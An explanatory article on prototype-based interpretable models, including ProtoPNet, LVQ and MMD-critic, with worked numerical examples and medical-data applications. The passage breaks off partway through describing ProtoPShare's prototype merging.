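# Prototype learning: models that explain predictions by similar training examples, and their limits on multimodal data

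## What is a prototype model, and why is it called interpretable by design?

A prototype model is a machine-learning model that classifies a new case by comparing it with a small set of typical examples, called prototypes, and presents those comparisons as the explanation for its answer. Classifying a case means assigning it one label from a fixed list, such as a bird's species or a patient's diagnosis. The idea is older than deep learning, but since about 2017 researchers have built it into neural networks, and medical researchers have taken it up quickly. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counted 486 studies that use prototypes in medical imaging, 401 of them from 2024 or later.

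Suppose doctors want to know whether a patient's shortness of breath is caused by heart failure or pneumonia. A prototype model for this task might hold four past patients, two with typical heart failure and two with typical pneumonia. If the new patient closely resembles one of the heart failure patients and is less like the other three, the model predicts heart failure and shows the doctor the matching patient alongside the prediction. *This Patient Looks Like That Patient* (van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar model, ProtoPatient, which predicts diagnoses from clinical notes by finding passages that resemble those of prototypical patients. It beat existing methods on two public datasets, and the team concluded from evaluations with doctors that the explanations were valuable.

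To calculate how similar an input is to a prototype, the model first uses its encoder, the part of a neural network that turns an input into a list of numbers. The space of these lists is called the latent space (or, in some papers, the embedding space or feature space), and the model compares inputs with prototypes there. The digit-reading network in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) uses 40 numbers per image. The example here uses lists of two invented numbers so the steps are easier to follow. In it, the encoder turns the breathless patient into (2, 3).

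| Prototype | Position in latent space | Squared distance from (2, 3) | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, patient A | (1, 4) | 2 | 0.33 |
| Heart failure, patient B | (4, 4) | 5 | 0.17 |
| Pneumonia, patient C | (5, 2) | 10 | 0.09 |
| Pneumonia, patient D | (2, 0) | 9 | 0.10 |

The squared distance is the sum of the squared differences, so for patient A it is (2 − 1)² + (3 − 4)² = 2. The similarity score grows as the encoded input gets closer to the prototype. Published models compute it with various formulas; this example uses 1 / (1 + squared distance). The model multiplies each similarity score by a weight and adds up the results for each class to get the class scores, or logits. If every prototype has weight 10 for its own class and 0 for the other, the class scores are 5.0 for heart failure and 1.9 for pneumonia. The softmax function then converts these scores into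 probabilities of about 96% and 4%.

(Some models skip the similarity score. Li and colleagues weight the squared distances directly, and in their simplest version, with one prototype per class and a weight of −1 on its distance, the answer is just the class of the nearest prototype.)

A doctor could check every step after the encoder with a pocket calculator. Prototype models are called "interpretable by design" because the steps shown to the user as the explanation are the same steps that produce the prediction. The encoder is still a neural network that nobody can follow by hand, and much of the trouble with these models comes from it.

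### Explaining afterwards, or building the explanation in

The alternative is to train whatever model predicts best and then use a separate procedure to explain its predictions, which is called post hoc explanation. Popular methods include SHAP, which estimates how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, and counterfactuals, which give the smallest change to the input that would lead to a different prediction.

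The best-known case against relying on post hoc explanations comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who co-authored several of the early prototype networks. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that decisions such as parole or diagnosis call for models that are interpretable in the first place. A post hoc explanation cannot agree with the original model everywhere, because it would then be the same model and the original would be unnecessary. If it agrees with the original on 90% of cases, it is wrong on one case in ten, and the reader has no way to tell which.

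Even an approximation that agrees well with a model's predictions can misrepresent how the model makes them. US courts use a proprietary score, COMPAS, to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple approximation to COMPAS, found that the approximation depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too, even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so an approximation can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS doesn't. Such an approximation would lack faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually determined the prediction.

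This argument shows only that post hoc explanations can be wrong. A recent theorem comes closer to showing that they tell a user nothing. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) starts from all the functions that the model might be, given what the user knows about it. Seeing the prediction for one patient rules some of them out. The explanation counts as informative only if it rules out more, so that the remaining functions can label a random sample of other cases in fewer ways. Common methods fail this test for models of unlimited complexity. Gradients (how fast the output changes with each input) and counterfactuals are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, and SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general. The same methods pass if the model is simple enough, such as a tree of limited depth.

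So a user who receives a SHAP explanation from an unrestricted tree cannot draw any sound conclusion about how the tree treats other patients. This result applies only to tabular data, and Günther and colleagues note that extra information, such as a guarantee that the model's output changes slowly, can make an explanation informative again. The result also doesn't favor prototype models, because their encoders are extremely complex functions.

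Rudin argues that, at least for structured data with meaningful features, the usual objection that interpretable models predict worse is a myth. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three if-then rules about age, sex and past offenses had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. The theory is that many different models often fit a dataset about equally well, and when they do, some of them are probably simple. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) restates the argument on the condition that the outcomes are noisy, as when two people with identical records fare differently. Recognizing a chair in a photograph involves almost no such noise, and Rudin grants that enormously complex networks dominate there.

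Most prototype models work on images, where the theoretical argument is weakest, so the case for them there rests on experiments. Li and colleagues reached 99.22% accuracy on a standard set of handwritten digits, against 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar size. The comparison is fair, but the task is very easy. Medical images probably fall somewhere in between, because the input is a picture but five-year survival is a very noisy outcome.

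### Why comparison alone is not enough

Le and colleagues caution that comparing an input with prototypes does not by itself make a model more interpretable than a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results.

Some algebra from Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, makes the point sharper. Take one prototype $p_k$ for each class $k$, and let the class score be minus the squared distance between $p_k$ and the encoded input $z$. Multiplied out, this is

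$$-\|z-p_k\|^2 = -z\cdot z + 2\,p_k\cdot z - p_k\cdot p_k .$$

The term $z\cdot z$ is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. The remaining terms are a weight vector $2p_k$ applied to $z$ and a constant, so the model is a linear classifier. Calling these opaque-looking weights "a typical patient" makes them look like an explanation, but doesn't change the function. Using several prototypes per class, or a curved similarity score like the one in the table, breaks the exact equivalence, but makes the model more complicated and no easier to understand.

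*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) lists three reasons why researchers regard ProtoPNet, the best-known prototype network for images, as inherently interpretable: its last step is a simple weighted sum, its decision rests on the prototypes alone, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. Anyone can confirm the first two by reading the architecture. Whether the prototypes are meaningful depends on the particular trained model and can't be determined from the architecture.

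Projection helps by replacing a learned prototype with the nearest encoded training example or part during training, so the user can be shown a real image or a real patient. But the similarity a doctor notices may not be the one that placed the two encodings close together. Rudin describes a network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine and had nothing to do with the lungs. This is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the real task. Two patients could be close in latent space because of this shortcut alone, and the display would still show their chest X-rays side by side.

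### Nearest neighbors, class averages and heat maps

Prototype models have some similar methods, and the literature does not always distinguish between them. The oldest is nearest-neighbor search, which keeps every training case, finds the handful closest to the new one, and takes a majority vote. It also explains by example, but a prototype model has far fewer examples to inspect. The digit network of Li and colleagues has 15 prototypes, learned from 55,000 training images. An expert can look through all 15 before the model goes into use and object to a bad one, which nobody will do with 55,000. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, add that searching the whole training set is slow, and that the nearest case may be a poor representative of its class.

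Le and colleagues include a method in their survey only if building the reference points and comparing inputs with them are part of the network's training. This criterion is stricter than older usage, in which picking typical examples from an existing dataset also counts as prototype learning.

The name "prototypical network" is more confusing, because it belongs to a technique for few-shot learning, the task of recognizing a new class from a few labeled examples. In the method of Snell and colleagues, the encoder turns each of, say, five examples of the new class into a list of numbers, and the average of the five lists becomes the class's prototype. The model assigns each new case to the class with the nearest average. The method is meant to cope with scarce data. Users don't inspect the average, and it need not correspond to any real patient. In 2017, Li and colleagues complained that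 the word "prototype" was overloaded and specified that their prototypes had to lie very close to an actual training example.

The term is still overloaded. Of the 101 medical imaging papers that Le and colleagues analyzed in detail, only 26 give the user an explicit explanation in terms of cases or parts, so a clinician who reads "prototype-based" in an abstract cannot assume that the model offers one. The name of the technique doesn't rule out explanations either. ProtoPatient builds on prototypical networks, and van Aken and colleagues use the resemblances it finds to justify its predictions to doctors.

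Heat maps, also known as saliency maps, color the regions of an image that mattered most for the output, but they don't show what the model did with those regions. Rudin shows two such maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Rudin and colleagues compare this to a real estate agent who tells a client that the price of a house comes from the roof and the backyard, without explaining how. A better agent shows the client comparable houses and how their roofs and backyards led to the price. Many prototype models display heat maps too, but only to mark which region matched the prototype shown next to it.

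### Whole cases, parts and mixed clinical records

The four patients in the table and the prototypes in the digit network are whole-case prototypes, meaning that each stands for an entire past case. Such prototypes are awkward to use when a new case resembles one example in one respect and a different example in another. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a strawberry cheesecake recipe, whose topping resembles part of a strawberry pancake recipe while the rest is ordinary cheesecake. Similarly, there may be no single past patient who is a good match for someone with long-standing heart failure who has just caught pneumonia.

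A part-prototype stands for a piece of an input, such as a bird's head or a patch of an X-ray. ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced, works this way. Its explanation for a clay-colored sparrow is a list of matches, with the head of the bird in the photograph set beside the head of a training bird, the wing bars beside other wing bars, and so on. Different pieces can match different training images. In exchange, the user has more comparisons to read, and every piece has to mean something on its own. (Many papers, including the survey by Elhadri and colleagues, write "prototype" for both kinds once they have explained the difference.)

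Hospital data, unlike a bird photograph, usually come in several kinds. The breathless patient, for example, has a chest X-ray, an admission note, hourly readings of heart rate and oxygen, and a table of blood results, age and sex. Each kind of data, whether images, text, time series or tables, is called a modality, and one patient's data in several modalities make up a mixed clinical record. A multimodal model uses more than one modality, and fusion is the step at which it combines them.

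The worked example started from the pair (2, 3) and left out how a model gets those numbers from a patient's record. One encoder might produce both numbers from the whole record, in which case "similar to patient A" could mean a similar X-ray, a similar age, or a mix of features that no doctor would recognize. Or each modality might have its own encoder and prototypes, in which case the model needs a rule for when they conflict, such as when a patient's X-ray looks like heart failure but the blood results look like pneumonia.

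## How can a few training examples be chosen to stand for a class?

A model that compares the breathless patient with four past patients needs a way to choose those four from thousands of records. Statisticians and computer scientists worked on this problem long before deep learning became dominant. Their data were mostly short lists of numbers, so their methods need no encoder and are much easier to follow.

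A small dataset can show how most of these methods work. Seven patients have taken the same blood test. The four with condition A scored 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the three with condition B scored 4, 5 and 6. The score of 10 is an outlier, and the methods differ most in how they handle it.

### Learning vector quantization

Learning vector quantization (LVQ), which the Finnish computer scientist Teuvo Kohonen developed, doesn't pick training examples at all. It starts with a few prototypes in rough positions and nudges them as it goes through the training cases. Kohonen, Kangas and colleagues (1992), in *LVQ_PAK*, released several versions as a software package. The simplest is LVQ1, which, as *Supervised Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2020) explains, moves only the prototype nearest to the current case. If $x$ is the case, $w$ is the nearest prototype and $\eta$ is a small step size,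 the update is

$$w_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} w + \eta\,(x-w) & \text{if } w \text{ and } x \text{ have the same class,}\\ w - \eta\,(x-w) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The prototype for A starts at 2 and the one for B at 5, with a step size of 0.1. The patient at 3 has condition A and is nearest to the A prototype, so that prototype moves closer, from 2 to 2.1. The patient at 10 also has condition A but is nearest to the B prototype, so that prototype moves away, from 5 to 4.5. This one odd patient has pushed the B prototype toward the ordinary A patients, and later updates from the patients at 5 and 6 will be needed to move it back.

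LVQ1 switches abruptly between pulling a prototype toward a training case and pushing it away, so it doesn't straightforwardly minimize any loss function. Kohonen's LVQ2.1 moves two prototypes at once, one of the right class and one of a wrong class. It does so only when the case falls in a window around the midpoint between them, according to *A review of learning vector quantization classifiers* (2015). This concentrates training on cases that are hard to classify.

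### Choosing real cases by covering

No patient in the example scored 4.5. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, object that such invented positions are hard to interpret. If every case were an English word, for instance, a blend of hundreds of words would mean very little to a reader. Their own method selects real cases, and it treats the selection as a covering problem. Each prototype covers everything within a fixed radius, and the best set of prototypes is the one with the lowest cost:

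$$\text{cost} = \text{uncovered cases} + \text{wrongly covered cases} + \lambda \times \text{number of prototypes}.$$

A case is uncovered if no prototype of its own class lies within the radius. Each case adds one to the second count for every prototype of another class within the radius. The number λ is the penalty for each additional prototype.

In the example, with a radius of 1 (counting a distance of exactly 1 as inside), a prototype at 2 covers the A patients at 1, 2 and 3, and a prototype at 5 covers all the B patients. Neither covers a patient from the other class. A prototype at 3 would be worse than one at 2, since it would miss the patient at 1 and wrongly cover the one at 4. Only the outlier is left. The total penalty is 1 + 2λ if it stays uncovered and 3λ if it gets its own prototype, so it gets one if λ is below 1 but not if λ is above 1.

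Bien and Tibshirani usually set λ, the penalty for each prototype, to one divided by the number of training cases. This is far below 1, so their method tends to keep outliers. Finding the exact set with the lowest total penalty would take too long, so the algorithm adds one prototype at a time, choosing the one that reduces the penalty most. They tried it on 7,291 images of handwritten digits. The first prototype was a "1" that covered 986 of the 1,005 ones and four images of other digits. Each of the 2,914 prototypes added after the first 458 covered only itself.

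With this set of 3,372 prototypes, assigning each new image to the class of its nearest prototype gave an error rate of 2.49%, against 3.09% when every training image served as a prototype. But 3,372 prototypes are too many for a person to look through. A λ above 1 would remove the ones that cover only themselves, but it would also raise the error rate.

The number of prototypes chosen for a class reflects how much its examples vary. The method kept only seven of the ones but 493 of the 1,194 zeros, because people write "1" in much the same way but write "0" in many different ways.

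The lists of prototypes were much shorter for small medical tables. On a heart disease dataset, a classifier that kept only four patients had an error rate of 13.3%, against 23.3% when it kept all 180 training patients. On a diabetes dataset, keeping 12 patients gave an error rate of 24.2%, against 28.9% for all 512. However, the heart disease test set had only 90 patients, and the improvement depended on how the method measured distance. With ordinary straight-line distance, six prototypes and the full training set both had an error rate of 21.1%.

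### Typical cases and borderline cases

"Typical", "covering" and "discriminative" sound like similar things to want from a prototype, but they pick out different patients.

| What the prototype should do | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Be the average of its class | 4 | 5 |
| Cover its class, λ above 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Cover its class, λ below 1 | 2 and 10 | 5 |
| Mark the border with the other class | 3 and 10 | 4 |

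The average is the worst choice here because the outlier shifts the A patients' average score to 4, which is the score of a patient with condition B.

The last row corresponds to an older family of methods called condensing, which look for the smallest subset of cases that still classifies the whole training set correctly. Bien and Tibshirani point out that condensing tends to keep cases on the boundary between classes, while their method keeps cases from regions where one class dominates. In the example, keeping the patients at 3, 4 and 10 is enough to classify all seven correctly, but so is keeping those at 2, 5 and 10. Both sets put the dividing line between the main groups at 3.5.

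Accuracy therefore can't determine which set makes the better explanation. A doctor who sees the patients at 2 and 5 learns what the two conditions usually look like. The patients at 3 and 4 show how similar the conditions can get, but this is useful only if the doctor knows they are borderline cases and doesn't mistake the patient at 3 for a typical case of condition A.

### Marking the features that matter

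A doctor shown a well-chosen example patient still doesn't know which of that patient's characteristics are typical. To address this, *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) sorts cases into clusters without using class labels, represents each cluster by one real case, its prototype, and marks each feature as important or not. In a collection of recipes, one cluster had "Generic Chili Recipe" as its prototype, with beer, chili powder and tomato marked as important. For handwritten digits, the important features included places without ink. A 7, for example, is blank on the left, where a 9 has part of its loop.

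The model assumes that cases arise by copying the important features of prototypes. Suppose a feature is color, the options are red, blue and yellow, and the prototype is red. If the switch for color is on, the settings in one of the paper's examples give red a weight of 51 and the other two colors a weight of 1 each, so the model initially expects 51/53, or 96%, of the cluster to be red. If the switch is off, it expects a third of each color. Training then searches for prototypes, switches and cluster assignments that together fit the data well. A case can also copy from several prototypes, which would suit the strawberry cheesecake.

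Kim, Rudin and Shah tested the prototypes on 24 people, who answered 384 questions in total. Each question gave the ingredients of a recipe and asked which of four to six groups it belonged to. Participants chose correctly 85.9% of the time when they saw the ingredients of a prototype recipe for each group, and 71.3% of the time when they saw an equally long list of each group's top ingredients from LDA, a standard method for finding topics in text. They took about the same time in both conditions and preferred neither, so they apparently didn't notice that the prototypes helped.

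This is decent evidence for showing people a real recipe instead of a list of common ingredients. But the participants never saw which ingredients the model had marked as important, so the most original part of the method went untested. The study also didn't compare the prototypes with randomly chosen recipes from each group, so it's unclear how much choosing the prototypes carefully helped.

### Adding the cases that prototypes miss

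Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* that prototypes alone rarely convey how complex a dataset is. Their method, MMD-critic, also selects "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. They do this because, according to their slides on the method, people overgeneralize from examples, and seeing the exceptions should counteract this.

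MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two collections of points differ. MMD-critic looks for a small set of prototypes that differs as little as possible from the whole dataset. Jitkrittum (2017), in a summary of *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, writes the score to maximize for a set $S$ of $m$ prototypes out of $n$ cases as

$$J(S) = \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S} k(x_i,x_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S} k(x_i,x_j).$$

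Here $k$ is a similarity that equals 1 for identical cases and falls toward 0 with distance. The first term rewards prototypes that resemble many cases, and the second penalizes prototypes that resemble each other. To find the criticisms, the method then computes

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x,x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\in S} k(x,x_j),$$

which compares how crowded the data are around $x$ with how crowded the prototypes are there. Cases where $f$ is far from zero become criticisms, with a bonus for choosing cases that differ from one another.

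If we ignore the labels and use the similarity $e^{-\text{distance}^2}$, the best two prototypes among the seven patients are those at 2 and 5, the same pair as for covering. The published algorithm would miss this pair because it adds prototypes one at a time to save computation, and it starts with 3 or 4. With the best pair, $f$ is 0.14 at the outlier, the patient at 10, and at most 0.06 at the other remaining patients, so the outlier is the first criticism. Bien and Tibshirani's usual settings would instead make the outlier a prototype, so a doctor would see it presented as an example of condition A rather than as a warning that the examples don't cover everyone.

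In a pilot study, participants had to sort photographs of animals into closely related groups, such as red fox and kit fox. Jitkrittum's summary reproduces the results:

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random examples | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |

Unlike the recipe experiment, this one compared chosen examples with random ones, and the gap was large. But it had only four participants, and the standard deviation for prototypes alone was 41 percentage points, so it provides almost no evidence on whether adding criticisms to prototypes helps. One reviewer for the NIPS conference (2016) objected that the criticisms look like the output of ordinary outlier detection, which the paper did not compare them with. Another suggested that randomly chosen criticisms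 might have worked just as well.

The distinction between prototypes and criticisms is still in use. *SAMOSA* (2025), which presents a method for choosing which data people should label next, likens its typical samples to prototypes and its atypical ones to criticisms. It suggests that the atypical samples could help people label more accurately, but leaves this for future work.

### Medical tables with gaps and rare diseases

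Hospital tables often have many missing values and far more healthy people than patients. LVQ has turned out to be easy to adapt to both problems. Ghosh, Baranowski and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Modeling and Visualization of Biomedical Data*, build on a later version with an explicit cost. For each training case, let $d_{+}$ be the distance to the nearest prototype of the right class and $d_{-}$ the distance to the nearest prototype of a wrong class. The cost is

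$$\frac{d_{+}-d_{-}}{d_{+}+d_{-}},$$

which is negative when the model classifies the case correctly. The model also learns how much weight each feature should have in the distance.

Ghosh and colleagues replaced the distance between a patient and a prototype with a measure based on the angle between their values, using only the values available for that patient. For rare diseases, they either generated artificial patients or penalized some mistakes more heavily in training, most of all classifying a sick patient as healthy. They also developed a variant that outputs probabilities and a way to average 100 trained models into one that people can still inspect.

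The main dataset has urine measurements of 32 substances from 829 healthy people and 178 patients with one of six rare hormone disorders. It took more than two decades to collect, and laboratories measured some of the substances only in the later years. The other dataset covers 164 healthy people and 139 patients with four categories of heart disease. The table compares random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, with averaged LVQ models that used the adjustable costs.

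| Dataset | Model | Sick people identified as sick | Healthy people identified as healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormone disorders | LVQ | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| Hormone disorders | Random forest, 100 trees | 94.1% | 99.8% |
| Heart disease | LVQ | 92.8% | 65.3% |
| Heart disease | Random forest, 200 trees | 74.6% | 86.1% |

For the hormone disorders, this means about six or seven fewer missed patients and 14 more false alarms, which is probably worthwhile for a life-threatening condition. For heart disease, the LVQ model wrongly flags a third of the healthy people. The forests did not have the adjustable penalties, so the comparison slightly favors LVQ, but an averaged LVQ model without them still identified 96.6% of the patients with hormone disorders.

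Missing values are usually filled in with statistical estimates, but this made LVQ less accurate when many values were missing. On artificial data with 60% of the values missing for systematic reasons, the angle-based LVQ model had an error rate of 27% when it ignored the missing values and 35% when they were filled in. A random forest with filled-in values did slightly better, at 25%.

These models have one prototype per disorder, which is a profile of 496 ratios between pairs of substances rather than a real patient. The learned weights show which ratios matter. For three of the six disorders, fewer than ten ratios were enough for nearly all of the model's accuracy. A specialist can check such a short list against what is known about the disease, because each ratio is meaningful by itself. Single pixels of an X-ray are not meaningful by themselves, so prototype networks for images have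 to learn a latent space along with the prototypes, and use projection to get from a learned point back to a real patient.

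## How does a neural network learn prototypes and tie them to training examples?

Li and colleagues' digit network, an early prototype network for images, does not use projection. It stores each prototype as a list of 40 numbers that need not match any training image exactly. A second network, called a decoder, turns this list back into a picture to show the user. The encoder and decoder are trained together so that an image passed through both comes out looking much the same.

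Training lowers a loss, a number that grows with the network's mistakes. Here the loss has four terms:

$$L = E + \lambda R + \lambda_1 R_1 + \lambda_2 R_2 .$$

$E$ penalizes wrong classifications and $R$ penalizes poor reconstructions. The λs set how much the other terms count relative to $E$, and Li and colleagues used 0.05 for all three. If $z_i$ is the encoding of training image $i$ (out of $n$) and $p_j$ is prototype $j$ (out of $m$), the last two terms are

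$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_i \|p_j - z_i\|^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_j \|z_i - p_j\|^2 .$$

$R_1$ pulls every prototype toward some training image, and $R_2$ pulls every training image toward some prototype. Suppose three images have encodings 1, 2 and 9, and two prototypes are at 1 and 2. $R_1$ is zero because each prototype matches an image, but $R_2$ is 49/3, or about 16, because the image at 9 has no prototype nearby. Moving the second prototype from 2 to 9 keeps $R_1$ at zero and reduces $R_2$ to 1/3.

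Li and colleagues tried training without these terms on computer-generated pictures of cars, where the network had to recognize which of 11 angles the car was facing. Without $R_1$, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images. Without $R_2$, some prototypes looked alike, and together they covered the data badly. The full network classified 93.5% of the 154 test pictures correctly, against 94.2% for a network with no decoder or prototypes, a difference of one picture.

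The decoded cars all had the same average color, since color is irrelevant to the angle. On a dataset of clothing, the prototypes lost details such as stripes and collars. Losing such detail is harmless for simple pictures, but Chen and colleagues report that the decoder doesn't produce realistic prototypes when trained on natural photographs. They don't explain why, but a likely cause is that classifying and reconstructing need different information. Forty numbers can describe a pen stroke, but a photograph of a bird in a tree is full of leaves and light that have nothing to do with the species. An encoder can discard these details and still classify well, but the decoder then can't reconstruct them.

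### ProtoPNet's grid and three training stages

ProtoPNet needs no decoder, because projection gives it a real piece of a training image to display for each prototype. Its encoder is a standard image-recognition network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, with two small layers added. It turns a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into a 7-by-7 grid and describes each cell with 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Each cell's numbers form an encoded patch, and a prototype is a list of numbers of the same length. Each class gets ten prototypes, so the model starts with 2,000 for the main dataset, CUB-200-2011, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each prototype, the model finds the closest of the 49 patches in a new photograph and computes a similarity score. It then weights the scores and adds them up, as in the example of the breathless patient.

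Training has three stages, which can repeat.

**Learning the latent space.** The first stage adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together. The weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. The loss is the usual classification loss plus $\lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep}$, where

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p_j \in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z \in x_i}\|z-p_j\|^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p_j \notin P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z \in x_i}\|z-p_j\|^2 .$$

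Here $z \in x_i$ runs over the 49 patches of photograph $i$, and $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for its correct class. Suppose the smallest squared distance between the patches of a clay-colored sparrow photograph and the ten prototypes of its own species is 0.2, and the smallest to the other 1,990 prototypes is 0.9. Before averaging, the photograph adds 0.2 to the cluster cost and −0.9 to the separation cost. Training lowers the total by reducing the first distance and increasing the second.

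**Projection.** The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from any training photograph of the same class:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z_j}\|z-p_j\| ,$$

where $Z_j$ contains all those patches. For a species with 30 training photographs, the search covers 1,470 patches. The $R_1$ term of Li and colleagues only encourages prototypes to be close to a training example, while projection forces them to coincide with one.

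**Fitting the weights.** The third stage freezes the encoder and prototypes and adjusts only the weights. It adds a penalty proportional to the absolute value of each weight between a prototype and a class other than its own, which pushes these weights from −0.5 toward zero. Chen and colleagues want them near zero so that the model relies less on reasoning such as "this is a sparrow because it doesn't look like a woodpecker". This optimization problem is convex, meaning that any local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum.

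Some prototypes end up closest to patches from a mixture of species. These usually show background, and the model can prune them automatically.

### How much projection can change

Projection moves the prototypes after the model has learned to classify with them, so it could change predictions. Chen and colleagues proved a theorem that limits the damage. Let each class have $m'$ prototypes, and let δ be a number between 0 and 1 that controls how far projection may move them. Under certain conditions, the score of the correct class falls by at most

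$$\Delta = m'\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big),$$

and the score of any other class rises by at most the same amount. If the correct class was ahead of the runner-up by at least 2Δ, the prediction doesn't change.

They describe this as covering images that the model classified "with some confidence", but the required confidence is very high. The product $(1+\delta)(2-\delta)$ equals $2+\delta(1-\delta)$, which is always more than 2. With ten prototypes per class, Δ is therefore more than 10 log 2, or about 6.9, and the lead must be more than about 13.9. After the softmax, the top class is then more than 2²⁰ (about a million) times as probable as the runner-up.

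Such leads are possible. In one of the paper's examples, a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 on a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 on one for Brewer's sparrow. If all ten pairs of prototypes differed by that much, the lead would be about 25. But the theorem doesn't cover predictions with small leads, where a small shift in the prototypes is most likely to matter.

The bound is also loose. If projection didn't move any prototype, no score would change, but the theorem would still allow the correct class to lose 6.9. And its conditions are strict:

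- The weights between prototypes and other classes must be zero. At the first projection they are −0.5.
- The photograph must have a patch within a distance of 1 from every prototype of the correct class, which could fail if the bird's tail is out of the frame.
- Prototypes of the wrong classes may move by at most about a fifth of their distance from the photograph's nearest patch.

So the theorem is correct, but a user can learn little from it about a real model, and there isn't much other theory. Elhadri and colleagues found less theoretical analysis in recent part-prototype papers than in the early ones, and what there is mostly concerns projection.

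Experiments suggest that projection reduces accuracy somewhat. *ProtoSolo* (2025) trained both ProtoPNet and a newer model with and without projection, and both were more accurate without it. Some recent methods keep the learned prototype and only look up a similar training patch to display. That patch only illustrates the prototype, so the user has to trust that it is close to what the model actually compares with.

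### Ten prototypes on the same wing

A species' ten prototypes often fail to show ten different things about it. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) gives an example in which six of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes for one species show nearly identical wing patterns. For the American goldfinch, five of the ten show the background.

In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured whether prototypes of the same class match different parts of an image. They drew a box around the spot where each prototype of the correct class matched best and calculated how much the boxes overlapped. Their distinctiveness score is 100% if no boxes overlap and 0% if they all coincide. A ProtoPNet with five prototypes per class and a modern encoder scored 12%.

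This can happen because the cluster cost takes the minimum over prototypes as well as over patches, so each photograph needs only one patch close to one prototype. Once a wing prototype provides that match, the cost is the same wherever the other nine are. Copies may even lower the classification loss, because ten prototypes on the most distinctive feature all add to the score of the right class.

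Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, propose a deeper cause, neural collapse. When a network trains for long enough with the usual classification loss, the encodings of all examples in a class tend to converge toward a single point. If the patches of every sparrow photograph are encoded at one point, that point is also the best place for all ten prototypes.

Jia and colleagues say standard training inevitably produces duplicate prototypes, and argue that penalties for similar prototypes can't reliably prevent this. Measurements by Zhu and colleagues suggest this is too pessimistic. In their tests, TesNet, a 2021 variant of ProtoPNet that uses such a penalty, scored 82% for distinctiveness with five prototypes per class, though only 41% with three.

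As a remedy, Jia and colleagues propose AMP, a model that keeps the prototypes of a class at right angles to each other throughout training. Two prototypes at right angles can't be the same list of numbers, but they can still respond to the same wing. Rotating the whole set of prototypes together keeps the right angles and hardly affects the classification, so nothing ties any one prototype to a particular body part. AMP therefore needs two extra loss terms, one that concentrates each prototype on a small area and one that penalizes overlap between the areas. Without the right angles, its accuracy on birds fell from 88.4% to 85.2%. This shows that the constraint is useful, but not that neural collapse caused the duplicates.

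Lin and Wright instead give each prototype of a class its own attention head, a component that combines information from across the image in its own way. On their diversity measure, which runs from 0 to 1, ProtoPNet scored 0.15 and the version with separate heads scored 0.28. Adding a penalty for matching the background raised the score to 0.43, so more than half of the improvement came from the penalty. The penalty requires masks that show which pixels belong to the bird.

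*Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) describes BRAIxProtoPNet++, a mammography model that follows a simpler rule by taking every prototype from a different training image. This guarantees that the user sees different images, but several of them can still show the same kind of spot.

### Sharing prototypes between classes

Duplicates also occur across classes. Many species have a yellow belly, but ProtoPNet must learn a separate yellow-belly prototype for each, and its separation cost then pushes these prototypes apart. Prototypes with the same meaning can therefore end up far from each other in latent space, as Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020) point out in *ProtoPShare*.

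Their method starts with a trained ProtoPNet and merges prototypes step by step. It ignores the distance between two prototypes $p$ and $q$ and checks whether they give similar scores $g$ to the training images:

$$\text{similarity}(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sum_{x}\big(g(x,p)-g(x,q)\big)^2}.$$

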